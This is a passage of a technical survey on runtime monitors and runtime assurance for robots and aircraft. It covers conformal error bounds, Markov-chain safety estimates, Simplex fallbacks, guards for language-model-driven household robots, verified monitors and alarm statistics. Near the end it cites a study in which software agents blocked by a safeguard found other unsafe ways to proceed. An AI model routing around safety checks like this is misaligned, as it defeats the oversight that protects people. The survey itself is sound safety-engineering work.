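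Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, keep a guarantee when the change is small and the engineer can limit its size. One measure of size is the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. If the forecast error exceeds C in at most δ − ε of the old runs, it exceeds C in at most δ of the new ones. The rank becomes

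p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

With 19 runs, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, p is 19, so the engineer has to use the largest score, 0.26 m. A forecast of 0.30 m then gives a bound of only 0.04 m. With ε = 0.09, the engineer needs at least 99 calibration runs. If ε is as large as δ, no amount of data gives a finite bound, because the new conditions could add a 10% chance of arbitrarily large errors.

Zhao and colleagues first tested this on altitude data for an F-16, which they made by adding random noise to one simulated flight. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the 2,000 calibration runs and 3.5 feet in the test runs. They estimated ε at 0.142, allowed a failure rate of 20% and repeated the experiment 50 times. With the direct method, only the corrected bound reached the intended 80%. The indirect method reached it even without the correction, because its bounds were wider than necessary.

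The second test is closer to the corridor robot. In a simulator, a robot arm had to carry a box to its destination, bring it within 0.9 m of a human inspector on the way, and keep the box's speed at or below 0.6 m/s whenever it was that close. The requirement was

F(at the destination) ∧ F(near the inspector) ∧ G(near the inspector → speed ≤ 0.6).

The box started at a random point in a 20 cm square, and for the test runs the square moved by 1 cm in each direction. Zhao and colleagues also changed the indirect method so that it no longer had to divide the allowed failure rate by the number of steps. They scaled the errors at different steps to make them comparable and calibrated on the largest scaled error in each run, so a 5% failure rate over 200 steps would require 19 runs instead of 3,999. All the indirect versions kept a valid bound in more than 80% of test runs.

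After a shift of only 1 cm, the old and new squares overlap by about 90%, so the distance between the distributions of starting positions alone is about 0.10. At 2.1 cm it reaches 0.20, the whole allowed failure rate. The guarantee needs only a limit on how much the distribution of forecast errors changes, which can be much less than the change in the runs. For the arm's direct method, Zhao and colleagues estimated the change in the errors at 0.051, but they used 800 runs under each set of conditions. An engineer with 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on those instead.

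They used their estimate to check the theory. For practical use, they suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to swarms of drones in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, and likewise note that ε is often not known exactly beforehand. The bound is then guaranteed to hold 90% of the time only if the change is no larger than the engineer assumed.

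### Learning the chance of staying safe

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a violation instead of a margin. An expert chooses a few true-or-false conditions, and the state at each moment of a run is defined by which of them are true. A program counts how often each state followed each other state in recorded runs and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, a table of transition probabilities that depend only on the current state. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. In 31 of 184 recorded steps that began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off, the stove was on at the next step, which gives a probability of about 17%.

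For the corridor robot, an encounter might have the states "near and fast", "near and slow" and "too close", and end safely when the person is more than 1.0 m away. Suppose the recordings give these probabilities for the next step:

| From | Near and fast | Near and slow | Too close | Person gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near and fast | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Near and slow | 0% | 50% | 2% | 48% |

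Let s be the chance that the robot eventually comes too close, starting from "near and slow". Then s = 0.5s + 0.02, so s = 0.04. For "near and fast", the chance q satisfies q = 0.2q + 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.1, so q = 0.16. The chance of staying safe is therefore 96% when the robot is slow and 84% when it is fast. A monitor that warns when this chance falls below 90% would warn only in the fast state. If the requirement has a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, so the estimate also depends on how much time is left.

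Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. They collected 30 runs for each scenario to learn its chain. The table gives the average time between the first warning and the violation, in seconds, for three thresholds on the estimated chance of staying safe:

| Scenario | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
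| 2. Stop at a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| 3. Avoid a collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| 4. Stop at a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| 5. Stop at a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| 6. Avoid a collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7. Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms in safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The monitor warned before every violation. The 70% setting gave the earliest warnings, but it is useless in practice because the monitor also warned in every safe run. At 30% there were no false alarms, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation.

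In the yellow-light scenario, the rule gives the car 10 seconds to stop, so a warning 15.84 seconds before the violation came more than 5 seconds before the rule applied. This suggests that the warning was based on how cars in this scenario usually fail to stop, rather than on a problem in the current run. On a real road, the car would also need a way to select the right chain for its scenario.

In a second test, GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, controlled a simulated household robot. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the robot completed 59.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard stopped the robot whenever the estimated chance of staying safe was below 90%, unsafe runs fell to 2.6%, but completed tasks fell to 10.4%. When ProbGuard instead prompted the model to reconsider at the same threshold, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the robot completed 47.7% of its tasks.

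The probabilities in these tests have no formal guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the driving chains would need between 185 and 1,016 runs for the estimate to be within 10 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. Even then, the guarantee would depend on the chosen states containing everything relevant to the future. The state "near and fast", for example, doesn't record whether the robot is braking or speeding up, so both cases get the same 84% probability.

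### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in what an engineer must know beforehand:

| Method | What it needs | What a warning means | What makes it unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals without a model | the range of each signal | no values within the ranges can satisfy the formula | a signal outside its range |
| Model predictive monitoring | exact equations of motion, the permitted controls and the full state | no permitted control can satisfy the formula | any error in the equations |
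| Event model with a fit check | the possible orders of events | every continuation in the model breaks the formula | events outside the model, which the check reports |
| Forecast with a conformal bound | a predictor and calibration runs from the same conditions | the lower bound on the margin is not positive | a new controller or new surroundings |
| The same with an allowance for change | also a limit on the size of the change | the same, with a larger error bound | a change larger than the limit |
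| Markov chain | well-chosen states and many recorded runs | the estimated chance of staying safe is below the threshold | too few runs, or states that leave out relevant history |

Combining a physical model with a learned one suits the corridor robot, because engineers know its brakes well but can predict people only roughly. A network can forecast the person's path, and conformal prediction can put an error limit around that path. The monitor then uses the braking model to check whether the robot can still stop 0.5 m short of everywhere the person might be. If the engineers later fit better brakes, they can update the braking equations, and they would need new recordings only if people move differently around the modified robot.

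## Responding to an alarm

A warning prevents harm only if a person or a mechanism acts on it in time. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning called "altitude" and then "pull up", and an instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses the case to introduce runtime assurance, in which a monitor can trigger a change to a controller's commands or replace them.

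### An untrusted controller and a trusted fallback

The classic form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. An unverified controller does the normal work, a monitor watches the system, and a switch can transfer control to a simpler, verified fallback. The fallback doesn't have to do the same job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. For example, the corridor robot's normal controller delivers parcels, but its fallback may only need to brake.

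Aviation has a standard for this design, ASTM F3269. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents the design as an alternative to proving during development that a complex function is safe. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who are members of the working group, explain the reasoning in their paper *ASTM F3269*. The monitor, switch and fallback must meet the level of assurance that the unverified function would otherwise need. So must the "input manager", which checks data from untrusted sources before the monitor uses them.

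The standard also requires designers to examine every condition in which the unverified function will operate. In each condition, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a fallback must be able to keep the system safe. Otherwise, the designers must add what is missing or forbid operation in that condition. For example, if nobody has tested the corridor robot's brakes on ramps, the robot must stay off ramps.

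### How early the robot must react

A monitor that switches to the fallback when the margin of Formula A reaches zero acts too late. Suppose the robot moves at v = 0.6 m/s, takes t = 0.2 s to detect a problem and apply its brakes, and then slows at a = 0.5 m/s². (These are stronger brakes than in the previous section's example.) Before it stops, it travels

vt + v²/(2a) = 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.48 m.

If the robot begins to react 0.5 m from someone standing in its path, it stops 2 cm from them. To stay 0.5 m away, it must begin to react at 0.98 m, while the margin is still 0.48 m.

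The robot needs more room to stop when a person is walking towards it. Stopping takes 0.2 + 0.6/0.5 = 1.4 seconds, and at 1 m/s the person covers 1.4 m in that time, so the robot must react at 0.5 + 0.48 + 1.4 = 2.38 m. The example's rule for slowing down applies only within 1.0 m. That distance would be just enough for a person standing still, if the robot braked at once, but it is 1.38 m too short for the approaching person.

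Reacting at 2.38 m ensures only that the person is 0.5 m away when the robot stops. If they keep walking, Formula A will be violated even though the robot is stationary. The designers could instead require the robot to be stationary before anyone comes within 0.5 m, which is achievable with its brakes if people walk no faster than assumed.

Slowing down in advance shortens the reaction distance. At 0.2 m/s, the robot needs 0.08 m and 0.6 seconds to stop, so it can wait to brake until the approaching person is 1.18 m away.

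The switching rule must keep the system in what Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set, which plays the same role as the feasible set in the previous section. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design this rule for each system.

One method is to simulate the fallback continually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, compute

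h_I(x) = min{h_b(x_T), min h(x_θ) for θ from 0 to T},

where x is the current state and x_θ is the state that the fallback would reach after θ seconds. The function h is the margin of the safety rule. The function h_b is non-negative in states from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as standing still in an empty part of the corridor. The second part of the formula is the margin of a "G" rule, computed on a simulated run instead of a recorded one. If the robot is 1.2 m from a standing person, it would stop at 0.72 m, so its margin on the simulated run is 0.22 m. The fallback must have full control by the time h_I reaches zero.

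### Choosing a response

The right response depends on how much time is left and what the system can still do:

| Response | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | the breach does no immediate harm | it changes nothing in the current run |
| Alert a person | someone is watching and has time to act | people react slowly and may ignore frequent alarms |
| Correct the action | a small change is enough | it needs a reliable model of what each command does |
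| Slow down | the problem may be brief, or the data uncertain | it may not be enough |
| Hand over | the controller is faulty but the system must keep moving | the fallback must cope with the state it inherits |
| Stop | the system can stand still safely | it interrupts the task and may block others |

Singletary and colleagues correct actions gradually. Their system, Guardrails, mixes the controller's command u_d with the fallback's command u_b:

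u = (1 − λ)u_d + λu_b, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h_I)).

The fallback's share of control, λ, is close to 0 when the system is far from danger and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the fallback replaces the controller completely. With β = 10 per metre, λ would be 0.11 when h_I is 0.22 m and 0.61 when it is 0.05 m.

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The researchers count all 14 tests as successes, although the g-force briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded slightly late to commands. Engineers can allow for such delays by setting the limits slightly inside the true ones.

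### A learned component on an aircraft

The Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, applied runtime assurance to neural networks. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a system from Collins Aerospace and Boeing for steering an aircraft on the ground. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line. Three monitors estimate the same distance from GPS, conventional image processing and measured accelerations, and a selector uses whichever estimate has the highest confidence.

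The system then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Halting is undesirable because an aircraft stopped on a runway is an obstacle. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft may not have to halt.

To simulate a defect, the team trained one network only on morning images and tested it at 4 p.m., and trained another on afternoon images and tested it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer reports individual runs, so the results don't show how often the system would miss a fault or slow the aircraft needlessly.

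The programme also covered avoiding other aircraft in flight. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained a network to plan a route around another aircraft and back to the original course. The network succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 simulations, and the team demonstrated it on a Cessna Caravan in 2021. They concluded that a 2% failure rate was too high for the planner to work without a separate safety layer.

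*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a layer that predicts the other aircraft's path, compares it with the paths proposed by the network and a conventional backup planner, and selects a plan. The tests included a deliberately defective network. In most of the network's failures in simulation, the two aircraft had started so close together that a conflict was probably unavoidable. Switching planners at that point would not help, so the system must raise the alarm earlier.

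### A car that must not brake

Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested a safety controller on a one-tenth-scale car whose rule came from the film *Back to the Future*. When the car passes a clock tower 2.54 m from its starting point, it must be moving faster than 2 m/s. The unverified controller was a person with a gamepad. In LTL, the rule is

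¬tower U (tower ∧ fast).

The fallback brakes the car to a halt before the tower. It works only if v ≤ 1.66 − 0.69x, where x is the distance from the start in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. The speed limit is thus 1.66 m/s at the start and falls to 0.28 m/s after 2 m. A car that always stayed within this limit could not pass the tower fast enough.

The safety controller lets the car leave the region if the driver's commands include a safe way to finish. It holds each command back for 250 milliseconds, so it can examine a short sequence of upcoming commands. At each step it does the following:

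1. It computes all the states that the sequence could lead to, allowing for uncertain drag.
2. It checks that they all end either in the braking region or past the tower after a fast enough crossing.
3. If they do, it applies the next command and stores the rest as a recovery sequence.
4. If they don't, it discards the new commands and applies the recovery sequence stored at the previous step.

In the test, the driver first sent commands that would take the car past the tower at 2 m/s or faster, so the safety controller let the car leave the braking region. The driver then sent commands that might have made the car pass too slowly. Braking was no longer safe, because the car might have rolled past the tower below 2 m/s. The safety controller applied the stored commands instead, and the car passed fast enough.

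Abate and colleagues prove that this works whenever the car starts in the braking region and the drag stays within the assumed bounds. At every step, the controller either has a stored way back to safety or is already safe. However, their printed formula is slightly too strong, because its U operator rules out a car that brakes to a halt and stays there. Reading 1 of the supervisor's instruction has the same problem. The fallback satisfies the weaker rule G ¬tower ∨ (¬tower U (tower ∧ fast)), which lets the car stop before the tower.

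*Shielding* is a related method for systems with a finite number of states. Software uses the formula and a model to determine which actions are safe in each state, and the shield replaces any other action. Suppose the robot in the previous section's braking model is moving at 0.4 m/s, 1.3 m from someone standing in its path, and the rule still applies for several seconds. If the robot kept its speed, it would be 0.9 m from the person a second later, but it would need 1.1 m. A shield would therefore make it brake. Researchers also use shields while a controller learns by trial and error, so that it can learn to avoid accidents without causing them. Abate and colleagues point out that shields don't directly handle continuous quantities such as distance, so engineers would have to divide these into steps.

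### Checking a household robot's recent actions

A robot directed by a language model may take a series of actions that are harmless individually but dangerous together. *RoboSafe* (2025) presents a guard for such robots that checks the next action and the recent history. The guard blocks the next action if it is dangerous in its present context, such as turning on a microwave with a fork inside. If the history breaks a temporal rule, the guard makes the robot perform the missing action and then return to its plan.

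The temporal rules have three forms:

- A **prerequisite** requires one action before another. The robot must remove the fork before it turns on the microwave.
- An **obligation** requires a follow-up within a set number of steps. The robot must turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on.
- An **adjacency** rule requires the follow-up to be the very next action.

Prerequisites correspond to the precedence pattern G(q → O p), and obligations to the bounded-response pattern G(p → F[0,b] q). A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, derives the rules from the user's instruction, and ordinary Python code checks them. If the model leaves out a rule or gets one wrong, the code can't correct it.

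The main tests used three kinds of robot agent, all based on GPT-4o, in a simulated household. The table shows average results for the agents without a guard, with RoboSafe, and with two earlier guards, ThinkSafe and AgentSpec. ThinkSafe uses a model to judge each action, while AgentSpec uses human-written rules.

| | No guard | ThinkSafe | AgentSpec | RoboSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous instructions carried out | 84.1% | 7.6% | 66.2% | 4.8% |
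| Long tasks completed with the temporal rules met | 8.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 32.0% |
| Safe tasks completed | 96.2% | 24.1% | 91.2% | 89.0% |

The paper's headline 36.8% reduction in risk matches the fall from 7.56% with ThinkSafe to 4.78% with RoboSafe, which is less than three percentage points. RoboSafe's larger advantage is that it lets safe tasks proceed. ThinkSafe stopped nearly as many hazards, but it also prevented about three quarters of the safe tasks. On long tasks, RoboSafe quadrupled the success rate, but the agents still failed more than two thirds of the time.

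RoboSafe reports 0.15 seconds per action, compared with 0.13 without a guard. The 0.15 seconds covers checking and carrying out the action, but probably not the time the vision-language model takes to write the checks. A household robot can wait for the model before it turns on a stove, but the corridor robot would travel 0.6 m for every second it waited.

### False alarms and handing control back

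ThinkSafe's results show how disruptive false alarms can be when the only response is to block. Milder responses reduce the disruption. If the corridor robot slows down for a shadow, it loses a few seconds, whereas a full stop that needs a supervisor to restart it could take several minutes. The threshold for slowing down can therefore be easier to trigger than the one for stopping. Engineers still have to measure how often each threshold causes a false alarm.

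Returning control too soon can cause repeated switching, or *chattering*. If the robot brakes at 0.98 m and hands control back as soon as it has stopped, the controller may accelerate towards the same person and trigger the brakes again. Using two thresholds, as in the engine controller's requirement, prevents this. The robot could brake at 0.98 m and return control only when the person is more than 1.5 m away.

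Another remedy is a minimum time between switches, called a dwell time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) used a dwell time of 12.45 seconds for a wheeled robot with a learned controller. The Simplex design kept the robot within 0.9 m of its path, as planned, but the long dwell time kept it in fallback mode for longer. If a corridor robot with the same dwell time switched to its fallback every 30 seconds, it would spend at least 40% of its time in fallback mode.

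Before control returns, the monitor should also check that the cause of the alarm has gone. The taxiing system has an extra monitor for this, which checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data. In Abate and colleagues' basic design, the fallback keeps control permanently. They note that the car would stay safe even if the driver regained control in the braking region, because the safety controller would still check every command. For the corridor robot, engineers could let control return a few times and then require an inspection, since repeated interventions suggest a persistent fault.

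When several monitors raise alarms at once, the alarms may call for different responses. Nagarajan and colleagues require the switch to receive a single, unambiguous choice, so designers have to set priorities in advance.

### When stopping is dangerous

An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre it can safely continue, such as a level turn. For a cargo drone, Nagarajan and colleagues describe a fallback that ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it doesn't fly over people. A household robot that stops after turning on a stove leaves the stove on, so RoboSafe inserts the missing action instead of just stopping the robot.

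The corridor robot can usually respond to an alarm by stopping, but it should not stop in a lift doorway or in front of a fire door. In those places, it should move slowly to the nearest clear space and then stop. This fallback is harder to verify than a brake because it must locate the space and detect anyone in the way. Cofer raises the same difficulty for aircraft and asks whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the neural network. It may be simpler to keep the robot out of a doorway until the space beyond is clear.

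## Testing whether a monitor can be relied on

Before the corridor robot goes into service, someone has to accept or reject its monitor. That person needs answers to four questions:

- Does the code compute the margin that the formula defines?
- Do the incoming signals match reality?
- Do the formulas cover the ways in which the robot can hurt someone?
- Does an alarm leave enough time to act?

Each question needs its own evidence. A flawless program, for example, can't make up for a scanner that reports the wrong unit.

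### Monitors with a machine-checked proof

Most runtime verification tools in use have no proof that their code is correct, according to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026). The strongest exceptions have proofs checked by proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof.

Chattopadhyay and Mamouras (2020), in *Verified Online Monitoring for Metric Temporal Logic with Lattice-based Quantitative Semantics*, used the proof assistant Coq to build a monitor that computes margins for formulas about the past. Each operator becomes a small machine that reads one sample at a time and returns one value. A program joins these machines according to the structure of the formula. The main theorem is that, for every formula φ and every non-empty trace w,

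output of the monitor for φ after reading w = ρ(φ, w),

where ρ(φ, w) is the margin by the logic's own definition. The proof works from the inside of the formula outwards: if the machines for the parts are correct, so is the machine for the whole.

The hardest operator to implement is the minimum or maximum over a moving window. Instead of using Lemire's queue, the verified monitor splits the window into an older and a newer group of samples and keeps a running maximum for each. In the example run at t = 3, the older group is 1.3 and 0.9 and the newer group is 0.8, so the maximum is 1.3, as it was with Lemire's queue. When the older group is empty, the newer one takes its place. That step takes longer for longer windows and caused regular spikes in the measured processing time.

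This monitor can check formula C directly. Formula B needs pastification first, and the theorem doesn't cover that step. The program also uses 64-bit floating-point numbers instead of real numbers. Minima and maxima only select values, so rounding errors can enter only when a predicate subtracts its threshold. A NaN ("not a number") from a faulty sensor is more serious, because NaN is neither larger nor smaller than any number, so the theorem no longer applies.

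A reviewer also has to check the definition that the theorem refers to, and should read it in the Coq files as well as in the paper. The paper's printed rule for "since" has a wrong index. If the right-hand condition held at step 8 and the current step is 10, the printed rule requires the left-hand condition at steps 1 and 2 instead of 9 and 10. This is probably a misprint, because a later proof in the paper uses the correct steps.

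Chattopadhyay and Mamouras generate their monitor in OCaml, which they consider hard to use on small embedded computers. NASA's Copilot is meant for such computers and generates monitors in C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Dodds and colleagues, 2023) presents CopilotVerifier, which produces a new proof for each compiled monitor. The proof establishes that the original and compiled monitors give equivalent outputs for equivalent inputs, and that they either crash in the same circumstances or can't crash. If the original can crash, for instance by dividing by zero, a faithful compiled version can crash too.

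### Comparing tools on the same traces

An engineer who prefers a faster, unverified tool can run it alongside a verified one and investigate every difference in their outputs. This is called differential testing, and Chattopadhyay and Mamouras used it to find bugs in the Reelay library.

In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify VeriMon, a monitor that gives yes-or-no verdicts on events that carry data, such as a request from a particular device. Schneider and Traytel (2026) publish a current version of the proof in *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*. VeriMon processed about 4,000 events per second on a test formula, which is fast enough for a reference implementation. MonPoly, the unverified tool whose algorithm VeriMon simplifies, processed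 about 23,000.

The team generated random formulas with two to five operators and up to six variables. For each combination of size and number of variables, they tested 1,000 formulas on four random traces each. The comparison exposed two errors in MonPoly. The tool reported an extra violation at a position after the end of the trace, and it gave wrong results for some formulas of the form "α and not (β since α)", which trigger a heavily optimised part of its code. A third tool, DejaVu, differed from VeriMon in three milder ways, one of which came from a non-standard rule its developers had documented.

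*A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* repeated the exercise with a faster verified monitor, VeriMon+. It describes another error in MonPoly, which sometimes computed a wrong minimum or maximum for windows that exclude the present because it mishandled values that had left the window. Margin monitors also compute minimums and maximums over windows, so their tests should include a window such as [1,3] and a peak that passes out of it.

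Agreement between tools is weaker evidence that they are correct when the tools share code. VeriMon and VeriMon+ both use MonPoly's parser, so if it parses a formula incorrectly, all three can give the same wrong verdict. Agreement is also weaker evidence when it covers few formulas, and the agreement between SENTIL and RTAMT covers only five.

When two programs give different results, the difference doesn't show which one is wrong. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that randomly generated programs exposed fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool that analyses C code, and that Frama-C also exposed bugs in the test generator. Its author supports testing such tools but isn't fully convinced that their bugs pose much danger in practice. For a live monitor, the danger depends on whether the bug affects a formula in use. The corridor robot has only a few fixed formulas, so testing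 those on millions of random traces is more useful than testing thousands of random formulas.

The seven-sample example run is a good first test because an engineer can check by hand that its margins are 0.2 for Formula A and 0.05 for B and C. Further traces should include readings exactly at a threshold, the first samples before a window is full, missing samples, and NaN values.

### Injecting faults

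To test the inputs, engineers deliberately break them and check whether the monitor responds as expected. These are some tests for the corridor robot, which has a laser scanner, a camera, and the rules from earlier sections that limit the age of the last scan and the difference between the two distances:

| Injected fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The scanner stops sending | the age rule raises an alarm |
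| The scanner repeats its last reading with new timestamps | the camera comparison raises an alarm once the true distance has changed enough; the age rule does not |
| Every second scan goes missing | the monitor program detects the irregular sampling and reports a fault |
| The scanner reports centimetres | the camera comparison raises an alarm |
| The camera system misses a person 0.4 m away | the comparison and Formula A, which uses the scanner, both raise an alarm |
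| The controller ignores the speed limit near people | Formulas B and C raise an alarm after two seconds |

The testers need a separate record of the true distances, because a scanner fault would also corrupt the robot's own record. A simulator provides true positions, but someone has to connect them to the signals in the formulas. *SPECOLA* (2026) presents a tool that connects them through reusable adapters. An adapter can also contain a mistake, such as a wrong unit, so it needs a few tests.

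Each test should run twice. In the first run, the monitor records its alarms but the robot ignores them, which shows whether a breach happens without intervention and how early the alarm comes. In the second run, the robot responds to the alarms, which shows whether the response prevents the breach. The second run alone can't distinguish a successful intervention from a false alarm, because in both cases the monitor raises an alarm and no breach follows.

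The second run should also record how many tasks the robot completes without breaking a rule, because this number can be low even when the monitor blocks most unsafe actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of software agents in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This result comes from a single study, and the survey gives most of its main claims the lowest rating for certainty.

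### Checking that the formulas cover the hazards

The list of hazards should come from an analysis of the robot and its surroundings, not from the existing formulas. The reviewer then matches each hazard to a formula and to a signal that can reveal it. Formula A covers driving into someone. None of the three formulas covers parking in front of a fire door or dropping a parcel on someone's foot, so the designers have to add rules for these hazards or control them in another way. The review should also include test runs that observers considered dangerous although every margin was positive. Such runs can expose a missing formula or one that doesn't mean what its author intended.

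The tests also need to make each formula's condition come true, since a formula holds vacuously when its condition is never met. For each formula, the test report should give the number of runs in which the condition came true and the number in which the robot violated the formula. If the robot never violated it, the tests haven't shown that the alarm works.

### Measuring alarms and warning time

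A missed alarm is a hazardous run in which no alarm came early enough. A false alarm is an alarm in a run that would have stayed safe without intervention. Under these definitions, a monitor for the bare 0.5 m rule misses every hazard in which the robot drives into the forbidden zone, even though each of its verdicts is correct.

Testers can measure warning time in the runs where the robot ignores alarms. With the braking figures from the previous section, the robot must react when it is 0.98 m from a person standing in its path, which is 0.48 m before the breach. At 0.6 m/s, it would cover that distance in 0.8 seconds, so the alarm must come at least that early. The robot takes 1.4 seconds to stop, but it covers less ground each second as it slows, so a tester who required 1.4 seconds of warning would reject a monitor that is early enough. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s,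 the required warning is about 1.2 seconds.

If worn brakes slow the robot at only 0.25 m/s² instead of 0.5, it needs 0.84 m to stop, so if it reacts 0.98 m from the person, it stops 0.14 m away. The robot then breaks Formula A even though the monitor raised its alarm as designed. The tests should therefore include the weakest brakes the robot may have in service, and the report should give the shortest warning times as well as the average.

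The choice of monitor can also distort the alarm count. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) compares several monitors on a simulated run that violated its requirement five times. A monitor that computed one interval for the whole run reported the first violation, just after time 15. The interval's upper bound then stayed the same, so the monitor showed neither the recovery at about 17 nor the other four violations. To count alarms, the robot's engineers should evaluate the formula separately at each moment and treat consecutive negative values as one event.

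### How many runs are enough

Suppose the monitor misses no hazard in 300 independent hazardous runs. If its true miss rate were p, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, this is about 4.9%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, n runs without a miss give an upper limit of roughly 3/n:

| Runs without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
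|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

One miss in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. To show a miss rate below 1% despite one miss, the testers would need 473 runs. They should choose the number of runs beforehand, since continuing until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. Repeating 30 situations ten times each may provide little more evidence than running each once. If only 10 of the 300 runs involve children, the result for children alone is consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%. Searching for the worst cases is a good way to find faults, but the share of misses among those cases doesn't estimate the miss rate in service.

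When errors do occur, the testers can calculate a range for the true error rate with the Wilson interval, which Quansah and Bonnah use in SENTIL. For 12 false alarms in 400 harmless encounters, the measured rate is 3%, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is hazardous, and the monitor raises an alarm in 99% of hazardous encounters and 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 encounters, the expected numbers are:

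| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| No alarm | about 0 | about 98,990 |

Only about 1% of the alarms are genuine. If the laboratory tests used 300 hazardous and 300 harmless runs, the same monitor would raise about 297 genuine alarms and 3 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be genuine.

If the robot meets 200 people a day, it has about two false alarms a day and one genuine alarm every 50 days. This may be acceptable if the robot only slows down at each alarm, but probably not if a supervisor has to restart it each time. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this takes about 30,000 harmless encounters without an alarm, or 150 days of operation.

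The report must also state the unit over which the false-alarm rate is measured. At 20 samples per second, a rate of 1% per sample would produce a false alarm every five seconds on average.

### Standards and evidence from operation

ASTM F3269 bases the level of assurance required of a monitor on the function it guards. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, also calls for an assurance argument supported by evidence. The miss rates, false-alarm rates and warning times from the tests can serve as evidence in these arguments. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning calls on developers to monitor whether a system's inputs stay within the limits for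 which they have established its performance.

How developers built a monitor is also evidence of whether it can be relied on. *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* describes how Copilot grew from research software into an official NASA engineering tool whose monitors the agency can certify as safety-critical. According to NASA, the C code Copilot generates follows MISRA, a set of coding rules for critical systems.

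Records from operation can help measure a monitor's errors only if they show which situations were actually dangerous. Without a record of the real dangers on SENTIL's road test, for example, nobody can calculate its rate of missed or false alarms. For the corridor robot, staff could review every alarm and measure the false-alarm rate within a few months, but misses are much harder to find this way. If one encounter in 10,000 is hazardous, a review of 300 encounters without an alarm will almost certainly contain no hazard, however poor the monitor is. Evidence about missed alarms therefore has to come mainly from simulation and injected faults.
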